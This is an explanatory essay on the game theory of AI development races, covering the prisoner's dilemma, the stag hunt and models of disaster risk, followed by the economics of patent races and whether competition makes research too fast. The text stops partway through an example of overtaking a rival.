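# Prisoner's dilemmas and patent races: the game theory behind race-to-the-bottom arguments about AI

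## When is a race a prisoner's dilemma?

A race to the bottom is a competition in which each competitor gives up something they all value, such as safety testing or time to think, because it expects the others to do the same. Many people describe the development of advanced artificial intelligence this way. They argue that companies and governments would rather go slowly, but that whoever slows down alone lets someone else take the lead. This reasoning draws on older work on the prisoner's dilemma and its many-player relative, the tragedy of the commons. It also draws on the economics of patent races, in which rivals spend on research and the first to succeed takes the prize.

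Game theory is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. The players are the people, firms or states making the choices. A payoff is what an outcome is worth to a player, counting everything that player cares about. A chief executive's fear of catastrophe is therefore already in the payoffs and should not be counted again as a reason for restraint. A dominant strategy is a player's best choice whatever the others do. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing only their own choice. A game can have several equilibria, and the players may dislike the one they are in. An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone other than the chooser.

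### Dilemmas for two and for many

Suppose two players each choose between restraint and racing. The payoffs are T (temptation) for racing against a restrained rival, R (reward) for mutual restraint, P (punishment) for mutual racing, and S (the sucker's payoff) for restraint against a rival who races. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when T > R > P > S. Racing is then dominant, meaning it is the better choice whatever the rival does, because T > R and P > S. Both players therefore race and get P, although both prefer R. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised the game at the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, in 1950 and had two colleagues play it a hundred times, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*. Albert Tucker supplied the story about prison sentences to make the idea easier for an audience of psychologists.

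Hardin (1968), in *The Tragedy of the Commons*, described the same problem for a large group. A herdsman who adds an animal to a shared pasture keeps all the proceeds, which Hardin counts as "nearly +1". All the herdsmen share the damage from overgrazing, so his own part of it is "only a fraction of -1".

Suppose ten herders share a pasture, and each extra animal earns its owner 1 but destroys grass worth 3 to the group. The owner's share of that loss is 0.3, so adding an animal leaves the owner 0.7 better off, however many the others add. Adding one is therefore the dominant strategy. But if all ten do it, each gains 1 and loses 3 (ten times 0.3), ending at minus 2, whereas each would be at zero if no one had added an animal.

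The result depends on the number of herders. With only two, each would bear 1.5 of the damage from any animal he added, which is more than the animal earns, so neither would add one. Shared harm leads to a tragedy of the commons only when the person causing it bears a share smaller than his gain. The harm people fear most from AI would fall on the developer as well as everyone else.

Hardin's herders also make no rules, but the political scientist Elinor Ostrom found that people who share pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems often make their own. They agree on limits, watch one another and penalise those who go over. In the example, a fine of more than 0.7 would deter a herder from adding an animal, as long as the herders can see who has added one and reliably collect the fine.

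### Build or pause

In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) present the case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma before arguing against it. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI at least as capable as the most competent humans at every cognitive task.) Each side gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if both hold back, 2 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. Only the order of these payoffs matters, but it is hard to judge whether that order is right without knowing how much each payoff reflects the benefit of winning and how much it reflects the danger of racing.

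*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a 2026 essay by a philosophy teacher, calculates the payoffs from the probability and value of each outcome. Two sides each decide whether to build superintelligence, AI that far exceeds human ability, or to pause. If neither builds, nothing happens. If only one builds, it loses control of its system with probability q, which is a disaster for both sides; otherwise it wins and the other side loses. If both build, each has an even chance of finishing first, and only the first system affects the outcome. Suppose a win is worth W = 1, a loss −1 and a disaster D = −9.

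| Outcome for a player | Payoff | q = 5% | q = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| T: builds while the rival pauses | (1 − q) − 9q | 0.5 | −1 |
| R: both pause | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| P: both build | −9q | −0.45 | −1.8 |
| S: pauses while the rival builds | −(1 − q) − 9q | −1.4 | −2.6 |

At 5%, this is a prisoner's dilemma. At 20%, T has dropped below R and the game is a stag hunt, named after a story about two hunters who can catch a stag only together, though either can leave and catch a rabbit alone. Each player now prefers to pause if the other pauses and to build if the other builds, so both pausing and both building are Nash equilibria.

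The game stops being a prisoner's dilemma when the risk of disaster, q, is high enough that T no longer exceeds R. A player whose rival pauses should build only if the expected gain exceeds the expected loss, (1 − q)W > q|D|, which rearranges to q < W/(W + |D|). Here that threshold is 1/10. Someone who thinks disaster is as bad as victory is good would accept any risk up to 50%, while someone who thinks it is 99 times as bad would stop at 1%. A reader of the essay objected that fast progress might decide whether a leader dies of old age or lives almost forever. For a leader who believes this, W is very large, so the game remains a prisoner's dilemma even at risks that would horrify other people.

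A stag hunt does not guarantee an agreement. At q = 20%, a player who thinks the rival will pause with probability p expects −2.6(1 − p) from pausing and −p − 1.8(1 − p) from building, so pausing is better only when p exceeds 4/9. The general threshold for p is (1 − q)W/(q|D|). At a disaster risk of 11%, just past the switch point, it is about 90%, so a player with ordinary doubts about a rival would build. The essay calls an agreement feasible anywhere above the switch point, which is correct as game theory. It adds that the hard part is verification and assurance, and this part is very hard near the switch point because the threshold is so high.

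At 20% risk, making a loss −3 instead of −1 raises the confidence a player needs before pausing from 44% to 62%. The switch point stays the same, because nobody loses to a rival who pauses.

Other authors have reached the stag hunt with different arguments. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue that states which put survival first face a "trust dilemma", another name for the stag hunt, because a race to superintelligence would raise the risk of great-power war as well as of losing control. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, doubts that going fast is clearly good even for a selfish player. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, drop the assumption that the rivals are equal. Assuming that racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe, they find conditions under which the front-runner pauses and the laggard races, an outcome that does not occur in a stag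 hunt between equals. The laggard races because it has a small chance to overtake and will not get a better one.

Some heads of AI companies talk as though they were in a stag hunt. Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help* reported that an interviewer at Davos in January 2026 asked Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every other company and country joined in. He replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expected AGI sooner than Hassabis did, but said, "I wish we had five to 10 years," according to the World Economic Forum's transcript. He blamed the difficulty of getting "an enforceable agreement where they slow down and we slow down".

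Transformer called this a prisoner's dilemma, but Amodei and Hassabis said they would prefer to slow down if others did, whereas a player in a prisoner's dilemma keeps going even when everyone else stops. Their remarks are weak evidence, though. In both games a player does better when the rival pauses, so even someone who fully intends to build has reason to speak in favor of a joint pause. Amodei's "they" also referred to geopolitical adversaries, especially China. He was "very confident" that he and Hassabis could work out the competition between themselves, so the companies may be in a different game from the governments.

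### If the rival is certain to build

The case for racing rests on the lower half of the table. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher whom the essay quotes, wrote in 2024 that a country a few months behind might never catch up, and that an arms-control agreement would be unstable because breaking out of it is too easy. Take him at his word and treat the rival as sure to build. Then

P − S = −9q − [−(1 − q) − 9q] = 1 − q.

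The disaster term cancels out of the comparison between building and pausing, because a player who pauses still suffers any disaster the rival causes. At 20% risk, building beats pausing by 0.8, and it would do so even if disaster were worth −9,000.

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models this cancellation. Two states watch the value V of an AI system, and either can deploy it first at a cost I. With probability π the system is safe and the leader gets all of V; otherwise both states lose D. Leading is better than following once V exceeds I/π, which doesn't depend on D. But leading has a positive expected payoff only once V exceeds (I + (1 − π)D)/π. Between these values lies what Tan calls the suicide region, where a state deploys at an expected loss because it fears the other will deploy first. With I = 0.1, π = 0.8 and D = 9, the region runs from 0.125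 to about 2.4. Doubling D raises the upper limit to about 4.6 but leaves the lower limit at 0.125, so the worse disaster doesn't delay deployment.

Tan compares leading with following, though, and leaves out the outcome in which neither state deploys. Inside the suicide region, both states do better if neither deploys, and a state that trusted the other to hold back would only lose by deploying. Tan accepts that the result concerns a race already under way. As Tan summarises *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, Abraham, Kavner and Moon find that before a race starts, mutual restraint becomes stable once the harm from losing control exceeds the first mover's advantage. So the cancellation is sound, but how much weight it deserves depends on how sure one is that the rival will race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that racing may be warranted against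 an opponent who is certain to race, but they reply that such certainty is implausible and that a country's own conduct affects what its opponent does.

The cancellation requires that only the winner's system can do damage. In an exchange with a reader, the essay's author raises the case where either system can cause the disaster. If two builders each run an independent 20% risk, the chance that at least one system goes wrong is 36%, so P falls to −3.24 while S stays at −2.6. Pausing is then better even against a rival who is building. With these payoffs, that is true at any risk above 1/9. The prisoner's dilemma ends at 1/10, so the stag hunt survives only in the narrow range between the two, and above that range restraint is dominant. Much of the strategic argument therefore depends on a technical question about AI, which is whether a second dangerous system adds to the danger of the first.

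Beliefs about who is more careful have the opposite effect. Suppose the true risk is 20% for both sides, but each believes its own is 5% and its rival's is 20%. Each then expects payoffs of T = 0.5, R = 0, P = −1.05 and S = −2.6, so their overconfidence turns a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma. The disaster term also no longer cancels. The worse the disaster, the more each side expects to gain by building when its rival builds, because it might finish before the rival it considers careless. Tan calls this gain the saviour premium.

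### Playing again, and seeing the other side stop

In all these games, each player chooses only once. When the same players meet repeatedly, restraint can be an equilibrium even in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose each player holds back as long as the other does, and races forever after the first breach. Let the discount factor δ be the present value of one unit of payoff in the next round. Holding back forever is worth R/(1 − δ). Cheating yields T now and P in every later round, which is worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Restraint is an equilibrium when holding back is worth at least as much as cheating, which requires δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P). If T, R and P are 4, 3 and 2, the discount factor must be at least one half.

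The threat of punishment in later rounds is much weaker when a single prize can decide the race, because a cheat who wins it doesn't have to play those rounds. With δ = 0.9, endless restraint is worth 30 and cheating followed by punishment is worth 22, but a prize of 40 that ends the game is worth more than either. In Root's model (*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, 2026), repetition worsens the incentives of the United States and China, and conditions for cooperation appear only when Root adds risks that accumulate, such as misuse and loss of control.

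Before any decisive moment, however, there may be a long period of development in which a rival can respond. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies that period. It was prompted by Amodei's call in September 2026 to slow AI development so that safety research can catch up. In the model, two firms can speed up, pause and resume, while safety advances at a steady rate. Whenever the leading firm's capability is ahead of safety, both firms face a hazard rate of disaster, which is the chance per unit of time that a disaster happens, given that it hasn't happened yet. The firms race when the hazard is low and pace themselves when it is high, and in between either pattern can be an equilibrium. The threat of racing later can give them a reason to hold back now. Pacing becomes harder if firms can conceal their internal systems until deployment, because a firm that cheats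 can build a longer lead before its rival responds. The firms in this model count only their own lost profits, and pacing would be easier to sustain if they also took into account some of the harm to everyone else, which is an externality.

Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026) models a starker case, in which stopping is permanent. Each firm advances at full speed until it stops. Its profits rise with its own technology and fall with its rival's, and the danger ends once both have stopped. A little more technology raises a firm's profits by some percentage but puts all of its profits at risk from a disaster. For a firm that treats its equally advanced rival as standing still, there is a level of technology at which the hazard of disaster catches up with that percentage gain. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, no equilibrium goes past this level. A firm still advancing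 there after its rival had stopped would stop too. Either firm can therefore stop at that level knowing that the other will follow, so neither has reason to go on.

An upper bound of this kind can be far from safe. In one of the paper's illustrations, firms compete for market share and the hazard grows with the technology. When the contest for share is moderately strong, the bound is about 3.5 units of development, and the cumulative hazard up to that point gives a 78% chance that disaster strikes before the firms stop. If market share did not depend on who was ahead, the bound would be about 1.0 and the chance 22%.

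Slow detection can remove the bound altogether. A firm that stops first stands still while its rival advances, and the danger continues until the rival notices. If noticing takes too long, racing until disaster becomes an equilibrium, although there are still equilibria in which both firms stop. In Fudenberg and Koh's numerical example, this happens only if detection takes more than 15 units of time on average, whereas disaster would arrive after an average of one unit. Even very slow monitoring is therefore enough to rule out racing until disaster in that example, but only because each firm is certain that the other is rational.

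It does more damage if each firm thinks the other may be of a type that never stops, whatever it sees. If trust is low enough, the firms race forever in every equilibrium. If trust is somewhat higher, stopping at once and racing forever are both equilibria, and faster detection can make things worse before it makes them better. For example, suppose each firm sees only about an 8% chance that the other is rational rather than of the type that never stops, which is still enough to matter in this very dangerous example. If news of a stop takes more than about 2.3 units of time to arrive, the firms can still coordinate on stopping together. If it takes between about 0.6 and 2.3, each would rather keep going until it has seen the other stop, so both race. Stopping first and waiting for the other to follow is worthwhile only if the delay is shorter than about 0.6.

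## Why do rivals in a patent race spend too much and finish too soon?

In the games described so far, players either race or hold back. Competitors also decide how hard to race, and economists study that decision in models of patent races. The firms in these models risk money but not disaster, so any excess speed comes from the competition itself.

Loury (1979) built the standard model of a patent race in *Market Structure and Innovation*. Economists had long disagreed about whether monopoly or competition was better for invention, and Loury wanted to know how much competition was best. In his model, several identical firms try to make the same invention, and the winner takes everything. Each firm pays for all its research at the start and then waits.

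### Loury's model

Spending x gives a firm a hazard rate of success, h(x). For example, a rate of 0.3 a year gives a 26% chance of success in the first year and an average wait of 1/0.3, or about 3.3 years. The rate stays the same however long the firm has been trying. In *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, a survey of research on competition and innovation, Gilbert (2006) calls this kind of race "memory-less". Until someone makes the discovery, the race is the same every day as it was on the first, so no firm can build up a lead.

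The firms' chances are independent, so their hazard rates add up. Let a be the combined rate of a firm's rivals. Someone then succeeds at rate a + h, after an average wait of 1/(a + h), and the firm itself is the winner with probability h/(a + h). The prize is worth V on the day a firm wins it. Money that arrives later is worth less today, and with a discount rate of r the uncertain wait shrinks the prize, on average, to a fraction (a + h)/(a + h + r) of V. Multiplying V by the chance of winning and by this fraction, and then subtracting the cost, gives

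expected payoff = V h(x)/(a + h(x) + r) − x.

Loury's formula has V/r where this one has V, because he treats the prize as income that continues forever. At a discount rate r of 10%, an income of 12.25 a year is worth 122.5 on the day it starts.

Each firm takes its rivals' spending as given and raises its own until one more unit of spending adds exactly one unit to the prize money it expects. Writing h′(x) for the extra hazard rate that the last unit of spending buys, the condition is

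V h′(x)(a + r)/(a + h + r)² = 1.

This is the first-order condition for the firm's best choice, and it leaves out how the firm's spending affects anyone else. Each rival's expected payoff has the same sum of hazard rates in its denominator, so whenever one firm speeds up, every other firm's expected payoff falls. With equal firms, an extra unit of spending by one of them creates an externality, lowering each rival's expected payoff by V h h′/(a + h + r)².

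The joint optimum is the set of choices that maximises the rivals' combined payoff, ignoring everyone outside the race. It takes the loss to rivals into account and therefore calls for less spending. Loury proves that, for any fixed number of competing firms, each spends more than the joint optimum. Economists still accept the argument: Bryan and Williams (2021), in *Innovation*, give it as one of two reasons why research spending can be too high. (The other is that a slightly better product may take most of a market from an existing one while adding little of value.)

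### Two rivals

Suppose each unit of spending buys a hazard rate of 0.01 a year, so that h = 0.01x. The prize is V = 122.5 and the discount rate is r = 0.1 a year. If two rivals spend 30 each, both have a hazard rate of 0.3, and the first-order condition holds:

122.5 × 0.01 × (0.3 + 0.1)/(0.3 + 0.3 + 0.1)² = 1.

Spending 30 each is therefore a Nash equilibrium. The firms' combined hazard rate is 0.6, so they expect the invention in about 1.7 years. Each firm spends 30 and expects prize money worth 52.5 today, which leaves an expected profit of 22.5 each, or 45 together.

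If the firms chose their spending jointly, they would maximise 122.5H/(H + 0.1) − 100H, where H is their combined hazard rate. At the best rate, 0.25, they would spend 25 in all, expect success in 4 years and net 62.5. The race brings the invention forward by more than two years on average, which raises the present value of the prize by 17.5, from 87.5 to 105, but the firms spend an extra 35 to achieve this.

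The two firms keep spending past the point where it pays them jointly, because each values winnings taken from its rival as much as the gain from getting the prize sooner. When both are spending 30, one more unit of spending still brings the firm that spends it one unit of expected prize money. Of that unit, 0.75 comes out of the rival's expected winnings, and only 0.25 comes from getting the prize sooner.

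The example becomes a prisoner's dilemma if each firm must spend either 12.5 (half of the joint optimum) or 30. If both spend 12.5, each nets 31.25. If one spends 30 and the other 12.5, the first nets 40 and the second 16.7. If both spend 30, each nets 22.5. Spending 30 is therefore dominant, though both firms prefer the outcome where both spend 12.5. If firms can spend any amount, no amount is dominant, since the best reply to a rival who spends nothing is 25 and the best reply to one who spends 60 is about 23. The only Nash equilibrium is still for each firm to spend 30.

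### Adding more rivals

By the same formulas, adding a third firm cuts each firm's spending to about 25.5 but raises the total to about 76 and shortens the expected wait to 1.3 years.

| Firms in the race | Spending per firm | Total spending | Expected wait (years) | Combined net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One (the joint optimum) | 25 | 25 | 4.0 | 62.5 |
| Two | 30 | 60 | 1.7 | 45 |
| Three | 25.5 | 76.4 | 1.3 | 31.9 |
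| Ten | 10.1 | 101.4 | 1.0 | 10.1 |
| Number grows without limit | near 0 | 112.5 | 0.9 | 0 |

A lone firm spends more when its first rival enters, because it could now lose the prize rather than just get it later. Each extra rival after that lowers spending per firm, because a firm with many rivals will probably lose the race however much it spends, and it has to pay in advance. In Loury's model, a firm responds to faster rivals by spending more only if its own hazard rate is greater than their combined rate plus r, which is never true when two or more equal firms compete.

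Even so, Loury shows that adding firms always shortens the expected wait for the invention, provided that each firm cuts its own research only slightly when a rival does more. The industry as a whole spends more, although someone who looked only at each firm's budget could conclude that competition was discouraging research.

The firms in this example lose money by hurrying. Splitting the work between them adds no cost, because two laboratories spending 30 each are exactly as productive as one spending 60. The waste therefore differs from the duplication people often describe in races, where several firms pay to find the same thing and only one gets to use it.

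Real laboratories have set-up costs, and these do make duplication wasteful. Suppose a firm must pay 10 to set up a laboratory before it can start research. With three firms in the race, each expects 10.6 before set-up costs and 0.6 after, so the third firm joins. With four, each would expect only 6.1 before set-up costs, so a fourth stays out. The three firms together net 1.9, whereas a single laboratory would net 52.5. Of the 50.6 difference, 20 pays for the two extra laboratories, and the firms lose the other 30.6 by rushing their research.

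The third firm joins for an expected gain of 0.6, and its arrival lowers the combined payoff from 25 to 1.9. *On the Direction of Innovation*, a paper about which projects researchers choose, gives the general reason. Firms keep entering a patent race until the average value of taking part falls to the cost of entry. But part of a new entrant's average share is taken from the firms already there, so the entrant adds less to the total than it receives.

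Loury reaches a similar conclusion for laboratories that have increasing returns at first, so that doubling a small budget more than doubles the hazard rate, and diminishing returns later. Firms enter until none expects a profit, and by then there are too many of them. Each laboratory is also too small. When expected profit is zero, the first-order condition implies that

h′(x) ÷ [h(x)/x] = (a + h + r)/(a + r),

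which is greater than one. The last unit spent in each laboratory therefore buys more than the average unit did, and fewer, larger laboratories would get more from the same money. Loury calls this excess capacity. If returns diminish from the very start, a small laboratory is the most productive kind, every firm expects some profit however many there are, and entry has no natural limit.

### Paying as the race goes on

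In Loury's model a firm pays for all its research up front, so it can't save money by stopping early. This fits a firm that builds a laboratory or a data centre in advance. It fits less well when most of the cost is salaries, which a firm can stop paying once a rival has won.

Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure and Innovation: A Reformulation*, changed this one assumption. Their firms pay a fixed cost F to enter and then spend at a rate of x a year until someone succeeds. The expected payoff becomes

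(V h(x) − x)/(a + h(x) + r) − F.

An added rival now makes each firm spend more. Let π be what a firm expects to gain from here on while the race is still open. Winning today earns the firm V but ends the race, so the firm gives up π. It therefore raises its spending until h′(x)(V − π) = 1. More rivals lower π, which increases the gain from winning now, V − π. Under Loury's assumption, more rivals also make a firm's money more likely to go to waste, and this effect outweighs the first. Here a firm that loses early has also spent less, so it wastes less.

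The example with h = 0.01x doesn't work in this model, because when the hazard rate is proportional to spending, a firm that finds it worthwhile to spend anything will spend without limit. The hazard rate has to show diminishing returns to spending. Suppose that h = 0.1√x, so that a firm has to spend four times as much to double its hazard rate, with V = 82.5, r = 0.1 and no entry cost. A firm on its own spends about 4.2 a year. Two rivals spend 9 a year each, and three spend about 11.5 each.

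The two rivals still spend too much. They expect success in 1.7 years and a combined net gain of 45. To maximize that combined gain, each would spend only about 2.5 a year, and they would expect success in 3.1 years and a net gain of about 50.7. One firm's success saves the others further spending, a benefit Loury's firms don't get. But any firm that expects to make money by staying in the race loses more than it saves when a rival wins.

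Lee and Wilde find that two of four conclusions Loury reached depend on when firms pay for research. Under Lee and Wilde's payment assumption, spending per firm does not fall as rivals join. Laboratories are not too small either, because a firm can expect a profit only if it has reached the stage of diminishing returns. The other two conclusions still hold. A given number of firms spends too much, and free entry brings in too many firms when there are increasing returns at first. Data on individual research budgets would therefore be a poor test of whether a race is wasteful, because the industry overspends whether budgets rise or fall as competitors arrive.

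### One firm and the threat of entry

A patent race can be too fast even when only one firm takes part. Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz showed this in *Industrial Structure and the Nature of Innovative Activity* (1980), using a model with no uncertainty. Each firm knows exactly how soon it will make the invention for a given amount of spending, and spending more makes it happen sooner. Only one firm does the research, because the loser gets nothing and any other firm would know in advance that it would lose.

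But if that firm planned to finish late and make a large profit, another firm could spend slightly more, finish slightly earlier and take the prize. In *The Timing of Innovation*, Reinganum (1989) compares the model to an auction in which firms bid invention dates. The earliest date wins, and firms keep offering earlier dates until the winner's profit is zero.

With V = 122.5 and r = 0.1 as before, suppose that a firm spending x finishes after exactly 100/x years. A firm with no possible competitors would spend about 29.5, finish in 3.4 years and make a profit of about 58. Under the threat of entry, the firm has to spend about 112 and finish in less than 11 months. The prize is then worth about 112 today, so the firm's profit falls from about 58 to zero, and a newcomer would have to lose money to beat it.

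The social optimum is the set of choices that maximises the payoff of everyone affected, including people outside the race. If the prize equals everything society gains from the invention, the social optimum here is the 29.5 that the unthreatened firm would spend, and the threatened firm goes far past it. (If society gains more than the winner does, greater speed may be worth paying for.)

This result holds only if the threat of entry is real. A firm that knew nobody else could enter would go back to spending 29.5. Counting active competitors is therefore a bad way to judge how much pressure a firm is under, since a firm with the only research programme in its industry can be as hurried as one with many rivals. In these examples, Loury's race with unlimited entry costs 112.5 in total and takes an average of 0.9 years, while the lone firm facing possible entry spends 112 and also takes 0.9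 years.

Dasgupta and Stiglitz brought uncertainty back in a second paper the same year, *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, which separates competition to sell today's product from competition to invent the next one. Competition in research increases innovation and can push it past the social optimum, as in Loury's model. But competition in the existing product market leads to less innovation than a monopoly would produce.

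The economist Kenneth Arrow argued in 1962 that a monopolist has less reason to innovate than a competitive firm. Gilbert explains that Arrow assumed the monopolist faces no challengers, even for the new product. Such a firm gains little by hurrying, because a new product mostly replaces profits it already earns. Once outsiders can also make the invention, the monopolist has a reason to hurry, to protect its existing profits.

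Dasgupta and Stiglitz found that under certain conditions a monopolist profits from preempting potential competitors, which means moving early enough that they give up. Suppose a monopolist earns 100 but would earn only 40 if a newcomer got the invention, and the newcomer would also earn 40. The monopolist would pay up to 60 to get the invention first, and the newcomer would pay at most 40. The monopolist can therefore outspend the newcomer and keep its monopoly. Gilbert cautions that this reasoning works best when the highest spender is nearly certain to win. If success depends on chance and the invention would make the old product obsolete, the monopolist invests less than its challenger.

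The second paper also found that firms in a competitive market may do their research too fast and choose projects that carry too little risk, although other economists dispute the finding about risk.

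## Which assumptions make a patent race too fast?

In the model, two rivals racing for a prize of 122.5 reach a combined hazard rate of 0.6 a year, although a rate of 0.25 would earn them the most together. That gap depends on assumptions that fit some real races badly: the prize equals the invention's full value, the loser gets nothing, neither firm can get ahead, and there is only one kind of research. Changing some of these assumptions, even one at a time, makes the race too slow instead of too fast.

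### What the invention is worth to everyone else

Winners rarely collect everything an invention is worth. Buyers often gain more than they pay, and other researchers learn from the result without paying at all. Let S be the invention's value to everyone, including the winner. Each unit of hazard costs 100, so the social optimum is the combined rate H that maximises SH/(H + 0.1) − 100H. The answer is

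H = √(S/1000) − 0.1.

If S equals the prize, this gives the joint optimum of 0.25. If S is 490, four times the prize, it gives 0.6, the pace the two rivals choose. Their race is therefore too fast when the invention is worth less than 490 and too slow when it is worth more. S can also be smaller than the prize, if much of the winner's profit is taken from an older product, and then even the joint optimum is too fast.

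The multiple of four applies only to this pair of firms. In general, the racing pace is socially right when S/V = 1 + a/r, where a is the combined hazard rate of a firm's rivals. If the example had three firms, the invention would have to be worth about 6 times the prize to justify their speed, and about 12 times the prize with unlimited entry.

*Rivalry and the Excessive Allocation of Resources to Research* (Tandon, 1983) argued that firms can do too much research even when much of the benefit goes to other people. Some duplication is useful because a second attempt raises the chance that someone succeeds, but competition can produce more duplication than is useful. If firms can discover different things, so many may enter that the industry produces too much knowledge, even though each firm does less research than would be best for society.

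Most evidence on whole economies suggests that firms do too little research, not too much. Jones and Williams (1999), in *Too Much of a Good Thing?*, modeled economic growth with forces in both directions. Firms do too little research because they can't charge buyers the full value of a new product, and because later inventors build on their work without paying. They do too much because they duplicate one another's efforts, as in a patent race, and because a new product can take over the profits of an old one. With realistic values for these forces, the economy typically did too little research, mainly because of the gains that went to buyers. It did too much only when duplication was extremely strong and the interest rate was also very high. In earlier work, they used estimated returns to research to calculate that the best level of spending was at least four times the actual level.

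In *Have R&D Spillovers Declined in the 21st Century?*, Lucking, Bloom and Van Reenen (2019) tried to measure the helpful and harmful effects of a firm's research on other firms separately. They used data on listed US firms from 1980 to 2015 and a method that Bloom, Schankerman and Van Reenen introduced in 2013. Firms can learn from others that patent in the same fields and lose customers to others that sell in the same markets. Many pairs of firms are close in only one of these ways, so the researchers could distinguish the two effects. They also used changes in tax credits to separate the effects of research from those of rising demand. Learning from other firms had a large positive effect, which outweighed the harm from losing customers to them. They estimated that an extra dollar of research returns 58% to society and 14% to the firm that pays for it.

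That ratio is also about four, but it is unrelated to the multiple of four in the two-firm example. The ratio compares what the last dollar spent returns to society with what it returns to the firm, whereas the example compares an invention's total value with the prize. When the pace in the example is socially right, the last dollar returns the same amount to both. If it returns more to society, firms are spending too little.

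Newer estimates also find high returns, although for public research. Campbell, Nelson and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the Economic Effects of Federally Funded R&D*, a US Congressional Budget Office working paper, modelled an extra $30 billion a year of federal research spending for ten years. Each dollar would add $3.57 to $3.82 to the present value of national output over 30 years, according to a passage quoted on the economics blog Conversable Economist (2026). These estimates may also be a guide to returns on company research, because Fieldhouse and Mertens (2025), in *The Social Returns to Public R&D*, found that high estimates for public research broadly agree with those for private research. The exact figures are less reliable than the general finding that returns are high. Mohsin (2026), in *Estimating the U.S. Government's Return-on-Investment on Scientific Research & Development*,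 warns that estimates vary wildly with the method and data, and that researchers rarely establish what would have happened without the money.

An economy can do too little research overall and still contain races that are too fast. These estimates are averages over many projects, most of which are not close races for a single prize. Judging a particular race requires knowing how much of the invention's value the winner keeps and how hard its rivals are working.

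### A prize for coming second

Suppose now that the loser gets a share s of the prize and the winner gets the rest. A firm with hazard rate h, facing a rival with rate a, expects prize money of

V[(1 − s)h + sa]/(a + h + r).

When one firm speeds up, its rival becomes more likely to come second, but the rival also gets its money sooner. If the loser's share is 5/14, or about 36%, these two effects cancel at the joint optimum. Neither firm then imposes a net externality on the other, so both choose the joint optimum without any agreement.

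| Loser's share of the prize | Combined hazard rate | Expected wait (years) | Combined net payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 | 1.7 | 45 |
| 20% | 0.39 | 2.6 | 58.4 |
| 29% | 0.31 | 3.3 | 61.7 |
| 36% | 0.25 | 4.0 | 62.5 |
| 44% | 0.19 | 5.3 | 61.1 |
| 50% | 0.147 | 6.8 | 58.3 |

With equal shares, each firm pays the full cost of its own research and gets half the benefit, so it would rather wait for the other to do the research. Together they spend only about 15. Any division of that spending is an equilibrium, including one in which a single firm pays for everything. Even so, they do better with equal shares than when the winner takes all. Most of the waste disappears once the loser gets a fifth of the prize.

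The best outcome for the firms may not be the best for everyone else. If the invention is worth 490 to society, giving the loser a 36% share slows a race that was running at the right speed and reduces society's net gain from 360 to 325.

The best measurements of how much losers keep come from science, where the prize is mostly credit. Hill and Stein (2025), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, studied biologists who work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. They deposit each structure in a shared database, which usually keeps it hidden for two to six months until the paper comes out. This let Hill and Stein identify 1,611 races between 1999 and 2017 in which teams independently finished the same structure before either knew the other's result. It was hard to predict the winner from a team's experience or prestige, so later differences between winners and losers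 are more likely to have come from the outcome of the race.

These races were far from winner-take-all. The losing paper received 21% fewer citations than the winning one, or about 44% of the pair's total, and was nearly 20% less likely to appear in a top-ten journal. When a little-known laboratory beat a famous one, the winner received only 46% of the citations. Five years later, scooped scientists were about 6% less likely to be depositing structures, and their later work drew 20% fewer citations.

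The 822 scientists whom Hill and Stein surveyed expected much worse. They put the chance of being scooped between submission and publication at 27%, whereas the database showed 3%. They also expected a scooped paper to get 59% fewer citations than the winner's, which would leave it about 29% of the total. In the two-firm example, rivals move slightly too slowly for their joint good at the actual share of 44%, but slightly too fast at the expected share of 29%. Researchers set their pace by what they expect, so publishing the true odds might slow a race.

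The 44% applies only to teams that had already finished their research when they were scooped. Papers scooped before submission to a top journal are rarely, if ever, accepted there, and a team scooped before depositing its structure takes 1.4 years longer to deposit it than a team scooped afterwards. A team that is well behind may therefore face a race much closer to winner-take-all.

### Getting ahead

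In Loury's model, past research gives a firm no lead. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* (Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues, 1983) studies races in which experience counts. In its first model, two firms work at the same fixed intensity, but one starts slightly earlier, and each firm's hazard rate rises the longer it has been doing research. One firm alone would expect a profit, but if both stayed until the end, each would expect a loss.

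Staying in the race becomes more attractive as a firm gains experience, because the early period of high costs and poor odds is behind it. The firm that starts first is the first to reach the point where staying pays even if its rival never leaves. The rival has not reached that point and would lose money by continuing, so it quits. Both firms can foresee this from the beginning, so a firm that would start even a day late never enters. It gives up even if its chance of winning is almost as good as the leader's, because it has no prospect of becoming the favourite.

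Competition returns if the follower can overtake the leader. When research comes in stages, for example, a firm that is behind might get lucky, make a preliminary discovery first and move on to the next stage ahead of its rival. Racing for the preliminary discovery may therefore be worthwhile, even if whoever misses it will then drop out.

The other way is to catch up before the rival can see it. Suppose the prize is 100, and in each period a firm can pay 5 to take one step or 20 to take two. Each firm sees what its rival did only after the period ends. If both finish in the same period, the one that has taken more steps wins, and a coin toss settles a tie.

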